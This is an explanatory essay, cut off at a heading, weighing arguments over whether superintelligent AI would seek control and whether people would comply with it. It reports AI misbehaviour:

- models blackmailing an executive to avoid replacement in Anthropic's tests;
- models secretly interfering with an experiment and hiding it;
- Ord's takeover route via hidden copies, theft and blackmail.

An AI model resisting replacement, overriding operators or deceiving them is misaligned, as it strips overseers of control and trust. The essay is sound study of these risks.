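# Could a Superintelligent AI Take Over Computers or the World, and Would People Obey It?

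## What the takeover claim says and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world's computers, or of the world itself, and people cannot get it back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the entire internet. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser or a command line. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected replies from security specialists, including one who called the idea far-fetched and complained of "science-fiction plots".

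### The picture from fiction

Most people first met the idea in science fiction. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the worry back at least to the golems of the Talmud. Its modern form starts with *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which introduced the word "robot" (from *robota*, forced labour). Čapek's robots are manufactured servants who revolt, kill nearly everyone, and are left not knowing how to make more robots.

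The rest of the idea came from film. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and demands obedience from everybody. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. Skynet is more famous, but Colossus is closer to the real dispute because it can't build anything itself and relies on people who fear its missiles to do the work.

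Most researchers who take the danger seriously worry about a machine that has some goal of its own, possibly a very dull one, and people happen to be in its way. They reject the plot of *The Terminator*, since fictional machines tend to hate people or at least want a fight. The physicist Stephen Hawking said the real risk was competence rather than malice. Still, the research and the fiction have always overlapped. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted the mathematician I. J. Good when filming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Good had by then published what is probably the most quoted serious argument on the subject.

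### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made the takeover claim before Good. In the BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) described a machine that would learn from experience. A schoolmaster would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would keep an index of its past choices and how each had turned out. He thought that such machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

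In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), people ban machinery because they fear what it may become. Butler had stated this fear bluntly elsewhere, writing that a time would come when machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world" (quoted in Gray, 2023, *The human era is ending*).

Turing does not explain how his machine would come to be in charge. The machine he describes has no hands or feet, communicates through a typewriter and spends most of its time on games such as chess and Go. In another broadcast in 1951, he mentioned that people could turn off the power at strategic moments, but added that they should still "feel greatly humbled". Scholars disagree about how earnestly he meant any of this, and IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents it as gentle, partly serious mockery. Either way, the closing lines of a radio talk deserve little weight as a forecast. But they show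 that the idea of machines taking control was respectable enough in 1951 for someone who understood computers as well as anyone alive to say it on the BBC.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave an argument for what Turing had only asserted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

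Many quotations stop there, including the one in History of Information. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, reproduces the rest of the sentence, in which Good adds that all this holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can stay in control of it. That condition looks odd, because people would be staying in control by following the machine's instructions.

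In 1965 Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built quickly because he believed that humanity's survival depended on it. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiographical fragment that Gray quotes, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings", he wrote of himself. Gray reads Good as coming to think that the machines would rewrite their own programming and stop being tools, not that they would be hostile. But the reason Good himself gives is human rivalry, which does not depend on anything learned about machines since 1965.

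Even if every step of Good's intelligence explosion argument is sound, it shows only that machines would become far more intelligent than people, not that they would take control. His phrase "left far behind" describes a gap in ability, and clever people often work for less clever people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to close that gap in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. From here on, the word means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom pointed out that computer hardware can run far faster than the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times as fast, though speed alone does not make a processor intelligent. He argued that a superintelligent system would seek power even if it did not value power for its own sake, because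 most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. A machine built only to make paperclips would have a reason to take over the world, because it could then use the world's material for paperclips and prevent people from stopping it. A system far enough ahead of every rival would hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

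### Taking computers and taking the world

Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. People use the phrase for two very different things.

A takeover of computers is lasting control of a large share of the world's computers against their owners' will. A worm that spreads everywhere but is gone within days would not count, nor would a break-in at a single company, however bad. A takeover of the world means that AI systems decide what happens and people can no longer take back control. The second condition matters most, because a government that lets software run its tax office has not lost control as long as it can take the job back.

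The difference is easiest to see in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. A botnet can include millions of machines, and its operator can use them to send spam, steal passwords or knock websites offline, often without the owners noticing. But no army or court takes orders from the operator, and the owner of an infected laptop can still switch it off. Colossus is the opposite case, in which two computers rule the whole human race. Who is in charge therefore depends little on the number of captured machines, and more on what relies on them and what people will do, or put up with, to get them back. Amodei's own warning put the possible damage from a seized internet at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is an enormous financial loss but not the same as control over people.

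Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operators little to keep going, while one made of AI agents needs models and computing power the whole time. A company that sells access to its models can watch for the agents and cut them off. Using openly available models avoids that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this dependence a leash that defenders never had on ordinary botnets. Defenders would have much less control if the stolen machines included data centres able to run the models, which is presumably the case that worries Amodei.

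AI systems could also take over the world without hacking any computers. If people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems they own, until they can no longer manage without them, that is a takeover of the world by the definition above.

### Four questions in one

The claim that a superintelligence would take over bundles together four questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones:

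- Would such a system seek control at all?
- Could it seize computers and hold on to them?
- Could it keep the physical world running, including the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that its own existence depends on?
- Would people comply with it, or could it do without them?

It is tempting to put a probability on each and multiply. That would be a mistake, because a system that people obey does not need robots: the people will go on staffing the power stations. A system with enough robots to staff the power stations does not need anyone's obedience. Written out, the conditions for a hostile takeover look roughly like this:

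*seeks control* AND *seizes enough computers* AND (*people comply* OR *machines can run the physical world*)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has an even chance and that they are independent. The claim needs only one of the last two, that people obey or that the machines can manage alone, so its probability is about 19%. Requiring all four would give about 6%. Independence is doubtful, since a system able to do one of these things is probably better than average at the others, and that raises the figure further. This doesn't show that the claim is true, but a sceptic who shows that people would refuse to obey must still show that the machines would fail on their own, as Čapek's robots did.

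### Orders and advice

Compliance, in the broad sense used here, means people doing what a system asks, whether because of persuasion, payment, threat, deception, habit or trust. It includes a contractor who installs a server for a client met only by email, and who may not know or care what the client is. Sceptics who object that nobody has to do what a machine tells them usually seem to be thinking of a narrower case, in which a machine like Colossus issues commands from a screen.

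Good was thinking of machines that give advice rather than orders. In a passage quoted on a page at Roanoke College, he expected ultraintelligent machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions", and Gray quotes him adding that they would need to do so to make up for the problems caused by their own existence. Following such advice differs from obeying orders because the machine's owner can always ignore it, as a driver can ignore a satnav.

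It is less clear whether an owner could "always" refuse a very good adviser. If the advice is nearly always right, ignoring it usually leads to worse results, and the right to refuse becomes mostly a formality for an owner who can no longer judge the advice. Jack Williamson imagined an extreme case in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, where robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm manipulate them into giving up every pursuit that carries any risk. Evidence about one kind of compliance therefore does not carry over to the other. Someone who would defy a threatening machine may well let a friendly one choose their mortgage, and taking mortgage advice is very different from going to prison on a machine's behalf.

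### Evidence about a machine that nobody has built

No superintelligence exists yet, so all the evidence is indirect. Arguments are only as strong as their premises. History shows why people have obeyed rulers and when they stopped, but every ruler so far has been human. Engineering studies can rely on physical limits that would also apply to a superintelligence, but they are weaker on what a much better engineer might design within those limits. When an AI succeeds in a security test or a real incident, that proves it has an ability under those conditions, but a failure is little evidence about next year's model. The conditions also need checking, since the agents whose break-in prompted Amodei's warning were, as Sabin points out, in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. Experiments on obedience and observations of daily use record how people treat the machines they have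 now. Surveys record what people believe, which is evidence about the machines only if the people know something about them. Amodei argues that studying the AI models of 2023 to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models are a rich source of evidence. He may be right about today's models, but a superintelligence could be as far beyond them as they are beyond those of 2023. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* makes a more modest case for thinking about scenarios, arguing that people can prepare for events they can't predict, as they do when they insure their houses against floods. That seems reasonable, although setting the price of the insurance still requires an estimate of the odds.

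## Arguments over whether a superintelligent system would seek control

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that a system could be far more intelligent than people without wishing to rule them. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. Popular Science also published the passage as *We're told to fear robots*.

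### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people it came from natural selection, a competitive process that produced both intelligence and a drive to beat rivals and accumulate resources. He argues that because we have only seen the two together, we mistake the drive, a trait of one primate, for part of intelligence. A designed system could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he repeats the argument and adds that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless megalomaniacs".

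The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar case in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. They also cite female Asian elephants and female orangutans as intelligent animals that, unlike humans, don't seek dominance. The elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species, however, sometimes fight over mates, and Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

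This is good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But the male elephants complicate the rest of the argument. They fight because only the strongest get to mate, so dominance is a means to an end. A machine with no testosterone and no enjoyment of dominating others could still have a goal that control would help it achieve.

### Control as a means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (2012, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means. Stephen Omohundro had argued along the same lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

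The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. Suppose the robot can predict the results of its actions and picks the plan most likely to produce coffee. In nearly every future where someone switches it off, no coffee arrives, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch scores higher than an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. The robot doesn't need to fear death to choose that plan. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell answers Pinker and LeCun by name. He argues that leaving out a desire for self-preservation makes no difference, because it will arise as a subgoal of whatever objective people do put in.

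Despite the tone of their disagreement, Pinker and Russell both think that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. Pinker finds this reassuring because a clever machine need not want power, but Russell is alarmed that it need not care about people either.

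Pinker also rejects the story of the paperclip machine. He argues that it requires builders brilliant enough to make an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. The objection about testing has some merit, but the one about understanding is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own first argument, that intelligence is separate from goals. If that is true, a machine could understand what people want without having the goal of providing it. Russell similarly replies to the roboticist Rodney Brooks that a machine may know its plan causes trouble for people but have an objective that gives that trouble no weight.

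Language models complicate this argument because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that they must grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development, but grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Still, developers who want to train a system to be honest don't have to teach it what honesty means from scratch.

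Russell's argument also doesn't show that a robot sent to fetch coffee would try to take over the world. The robot has a reason to stay on only until it delivers the coffee, perhaps five minutes, and taking over the world would take far longer. A system has more reason to seek control if its goal is large and lasts for years, and less if the attempt would take a lot of effort or resources or would be likely to fail.

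### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, a system must choose between two moves. The first leads only to outcome A, which might be shutdown, while the second lets the system choose later among B, C and D. If the four outcomes' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the second move allows the system to reach the best one three times in four. If the second move kept 99 outcomes open, it would do so 99 times in 100.

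The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. More generally, suppose the futures open after one move include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the system can reach each set only through that move. Then at least as many assignments favour the move with more futures as the move with fewer.

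Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the reward a system could expect from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over the goals it might have. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a position that leads to only one outcome has a power of 0.5, and one that offers a choice of three has a power of 0.75. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state that leads nowhere else, so when rewards are shuffled among outcomes, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under most of the resulting goals. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this, but did not prove, that optimal systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

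The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the conclusions that people draw from such theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Some means would help with a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue those means.
- Many would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep being paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, a takeover requires a system that would seek power even at the expense of anything else it values, and a theorem about keeping options open does not show that a system would do this. "Power" in the theorem means a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are, so a system that wanted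 to save the whales would seek it too.

The shuffling is the weakest part of the argument from the theorem to real systems. Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this does not mean that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Developers also don't choose goals at random. If they want a system to accept shutdown, they will try to make A the best outcome, and the figure of three in four doesn't measure how often they will succeed.

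Thorstad also has an argument he calls Dreamland. Applied to the small example, it replaces the single shutdown outcome with ten harmless ones, in each of which the system counts a different flock of sheep for ever. The best of the thirteen outcomes now lies behind the harmless move ten times in thirteen, so by the same counting, most systems would choose to count sheep. A sensible system would surely see that all ten are much the same, but that reply abandons the counting of outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive in the first place.

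A more promising argument for the third claim is that training often misses its target. Researchers rewarded one agent for leaving no dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand far more. He used one of Russell's scenarios to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer shows understanding, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had tools and faced a conflict itself.

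So the theorem does not establish that real systems will seek power. The criticism does not affect Russell's argument, which never relied on random goals. His argument does assume a system that chooses its actions by how far they advance some lasting objective, and people disagree about whether today's methods produce one.

### Amodei's middle position

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks such a system might turn on people, but he rejects the claim that it must. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses pessimists of treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof. He says that they assume a system pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency,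 and that real models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

Those motivations can be dangerous in their own right. *soup of numbers and operations*, by cyanbane, quotes a passage in which Amodei lists several routes to disaster. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels, and they might come to expect the same of themselves. They might decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude that they are in a video game and have to defeat all the other players. As he says, none of this is exactly power-seeking. If he is right about these dangers, disproving instrumental convergence would not remove them.

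Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. He said writers use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would be no safer. He is right about goals of that sort, but a strong goal of leaving people in charge would limit how a system pursued its other goals. Amodei's objection was also about how systems pursue their goals. A programming agent might understand the argument that seizing a data centre would help it finish its work and still just write the code, because training had shaped its habits rather than given it a score to maximise by any means.

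The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such habits would last. He argues that power helps with any goal that doesn't directly rule it out, and that a sufficiently advanced system would outgrow its psychological quirks and act close to optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. The comparison seems selective, since chess grandmasters are ruthless in their games but mostly not in the rest of their lives. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* goes further and predicts that artificial superintelligence will be callous by default, whatever people and current language models are like, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it. Evidence from today's models can do little to support or refute that prediction.

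Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei reverses the burden of proof by asking for certainty of disaster before anyone changes course. That is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't make the forecast more certain, and Amodei seems to have the better case on the forecast.

### What models did when facing replacement

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. By 2025 researchers could induce models to try something modest in that direction. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests in which researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm. In the main version, they told each model to serve American interests. The model then found emails showing that the firm was dropping that aim, that an executive planned to replace the model the same day with a system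 that shared the firm's new aims, and that the executive was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him, although nobody had told them to.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Twelve of the 16 models did so in more than half of their runs, while the other four rarely or never did with this prompt. One of those four was GPT-4o, which had given Thorstad good reasons for not spreading tumours but blackmailed the executive in 15% of runs. Many models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong and went ahead, so understanding morality did not reliably stop them.

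The researchers also varied the models' reasons for acting. No model misbehaved when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the firm's aims, but either one alone led some models to behave harmfully. The result for replacement alone is more surprising, because the model had no special objective and the emails described its successor as a better performer with the same priorities. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee should not resist being replaced by one that fetches it better. Resistance in that case looks less like Russell's reasoning and more like a role the models had absorbed from human writing, as Amodei suggests, although the experiment cannot establish which it was.

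The rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately closed off the honest alternatives, for instance by implying that other people had already failed to change the executive's mind. The researchers themselves cautioned that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives" (Fortune, 2025). Aengus Lynch, who worked on the tests, said in a post quoted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* (thezvi) that the team went through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail. The same prompts then produced blackmail in models from the other companies, so the behavior is probably not a quirk of one model.

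Amodei, quoted by Lockwood, answers the complaint that such tests entrap the model by saying that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. That justifies running the tests, but it doesn't make the 96% figure a forecast.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they looked for and found new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent working at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model's ability to describe its own inner states, and the project lead overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes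 blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored the scenarios to some of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. They report similar behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scenario where an agent faces shutdown.

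The agents in the laboratory scenario had little to gain from overriding their operators. They did it because they objected to what the operators were doing, which is closer to Amodei's worry that an AI could reach strange moral conclusions than to seeking resources. A system that disobeys on principle may be just as hard for the people in charge to control as one that does so for gain. But every system in these tests was trying to change one decision, and none tried to govern the company or the world.

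### From one decision to the whole world

Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, but the takeover argument doesn't depend on one. It does require several steps beyond the claim that control is useful. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which some badly aligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways, and the problem then grows until humanity has lost power altogether. The model tests offer some support for a weak form of the first step, but the second depends on much that the tests did not examine.

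To seek control of the world, a system would need aims so large or long-lasting that control would advance them. It would also have to care too little about leaving people in charge to be held back by it, and expect to gain more from taking control than from cooperating. That expectation depends partly on whether the attempt could succeed. In contrived situations, present models sometimes show too little concern for leaving people in charge. There is much less evidence that they have such large or long-lasting aims, though developers are working hard on agents that can pursue longer tasks.

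Not every system would have to meet these conditions. If 100 systems each had a 1% chance of meeting them, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Real systems are not independent, however. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei points out that companies use similar training methods, so their systems may fail together. This correlation raises both the chance that none of them seeks control and the chance that many do at once. A single system seeking control would still have to get past the other 99 and the people who opposed it.

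## Arguments over whether intelligence can make people comply

To take control, a machine with no body would need people to act for it, at least at first. The philosopher Toby Ord doesn't think that would stop it. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, he calls it a misconception that a takeover requires robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not by being the physically strongest people of their day. Ord thinks a system that can "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding" could do without robots.

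Ord sketches a route that he regards as a lower bound on what is possible. The system hides copies of itself around the internet, steals money, and gets people to work for it through payment, blackmail or propaganda. He writes that it would then be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. He is vaguer about how it would go from there to ruling the world, mentioning new weapons and the manipulation of national leaders. No criminal organisation has taken over the world, although such groups have long used money, blackmail and hired workers.

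Ord's three conquerors are also a skewed sample, because he picked them for having succeeded. Many eloquent people have wanted to rule and failed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar doubt after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he admits that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He now thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. A machine would have to acquire that kind of authority or find a way to manage without it.

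### Cats, emus and elephants

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence alone can make anyone comply. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can partly predict this one's behavior, but he can't talk it into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski chose Hawking because, like an AI running on a server, he could not grab the cat. Einstein could, but he would be using strength rather than intelligence, and Cegłowski thinks the cat would have a fair chance of resisting him.

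The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response says that a machine with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that a patient owner could train the cat with rewards. It also argues that people, unlike cats, routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, and that others can hire or blackmail them, so text alone will influence a person much more easily than it will influence a cat.

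Hawking's cat shows that talk can fail however clever the talker is. Owners still get most cats that need a vet to one, because they can also use carriers, food and force. A machine without a body would have to rely on people for force, so it would need some willing helpers before it could coerce anyone else. It could offer rewards much more easily, since it can send money.

Cegłowski adds that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, a machine might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat. This was a more reasonable worry in 2016 than it is now. People have no writing by cats to learn from, but language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people persuade, hire and cheat one another.

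He also brings up the Emu War. In the 1930s Australia sent soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns to kill emus to help struggling farmers. The birds scattered, and the army failed. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. That is a good answer when the more intelligent side can keep trying after it fails. An AI attempting a takeover might not get many tries, because people, unlike rats, would investigate the first failure and change their defences.

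*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), a review of Bostrom's book by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, raises the doubt in more general terms. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity its spectacular physical power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to relate to people as people relate to mice. Davis asks whether it might relate to them as an elephant does to mice, which don't take orders from the elephant even though its brain is far larger.

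In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same observation about elephants and gnats, then considers how much greater intelligence helps people. Someone with an IQ of 130 apparently earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly brighter than their voters on average, and Mensa "isn't a major force in the world". Grace doubts the objection that humans are too close in intelligence to show the effect of a really large difference, because in chess the gap between a poor human player and the best one is large compared with the gap between random moves and a poor human player.

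Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, arguing that the hardware speeds Bostrom described could make the gap between advanced machines and people far wider than the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Scientists who thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. Davis had said that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can eventually do whatever a fast one can, but Bensinger argues that saving time is exactly what makes fast machines dangerous.

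Bensinger has the stronger argument in that exchange, at least for work that consists of thinking. He grants that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build one may matter more than the speed of thought. The same limit applies to dealing with people. Suppose a machine emails a general, who answers an hour later. The machine has had the equivalent of more than a century to compose its next message, but it has learned only what the general put in one email. If he trusts only those who have kept their promises for a year, the machine also has to wait a year.

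Bensinger also complains that Davis wrongly attributes to Bostrom a belief in near-omnipotence. He says people are far from all-powerful, yet still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. This comparison comes up constantly in the dispute. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes it as compelling but calls for a sample larger than one.

### Where human power came from

The writer David Chapman thinks the chimpanzee comparison is historically inaccurate. In his online book *Better Without AI*, he points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he credits them to cultural evolution rather than better brains. According to a summary of his view on the podcast Fluidity, superintelligence "should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers".

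Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) uses the same history to argue that people would not be in the chimpanzee's position. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, while people have concepts, such as those of physics and computing, that would also apply to any future intelligence. That is true, but understanding an opponent is not enough to beat it, since a chess player can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose every time.

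Grace explains the point about culture with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob is an average American of the twenty-first century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power came from the intelligence of other people over thousands of years. A machine as clever as one human should therefore achieve about as much alone as Alice did. Someone twice as clever as Bob gets a somewhat larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, worked on it.

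Cegłowski had illustrated the argument with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He thinks Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to start making chips again.

MIRI thinks the argument from culture gets things backwards. It compares a server farm to villages of Einsteins rather than one colossal Einstein, because AI systems would share each new skill with one another at once and start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Grace largely agrees. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other, the two advantages that put Bob ahead of Alice. So the argument gives little reason to think people would be safe from a system that has already absorbed that knowledge.

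A machine can't get a place in society from the library. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, a wage, citizenship or the presidency, and on whether anybody listens to them. Other people grant these things and could refuse them to a machine. AI systems probably won't receive wages, because they don't need paying and somebody owns them, so their owners would get the profits from their cleverness. Nobody can yet verify what an AI system values, so an employer has a reason to prefer a slightly less capable person for any job that requires trust.

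Grace tests the standard argument for AI doom by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match anyone's idea of human welfare, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek power, so the argument would predict that they had destroyed us long ago. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and answers that the argument about AI should then include this point explicitly. The reply still seems good, because a company that set out to enslave its customers would need its own staff to go along with it, whereas a company staffed by copies of one AI system would not have that problem.

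### Power as something other people grant

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general view of AI on the distinction between intelligence and power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery words that have clouded people's reasoning. They replace them with "capability" and "power", which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and they predict that a growing share of human work will be supervising AI.

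In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated this view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that doubled its abilities overnight would still have the same permissions, though it might then find a way around them. But Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that keeping a system under control without first giving it the right values is possible and not especially hard.

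They also say that the limits *should* lie outside, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. That weakens it as a forecast, because people who set limits can also lift them, and they have commercial reasons to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of the big decisions about running a company to AI. Those executives could still overrule the system, but their right to do so might become a formality.

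Whether this would be a loss of control depends on what "control" means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks separately what must be true for AI systems' gain in power to leave humans without power. One party can gain power without another losing it. An executive with a good adviser, for example, may be able to do more than before. But if she could no longer run the company without the adviser, her power would depend on the adviser's continued cooperation.

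Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to push human ability to the maximum in such tasks. They replied that he had misread them. In their view, human ability includes the use of tools such as AI, so progress in AI improves human performance too. Even if their prediction holds, most of what a takeover would need from people would not look like acting against their own interest. For example, a landlord would see renting a warehouse to a company that always pays on time as good business.

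### Refusing a brilliant argument

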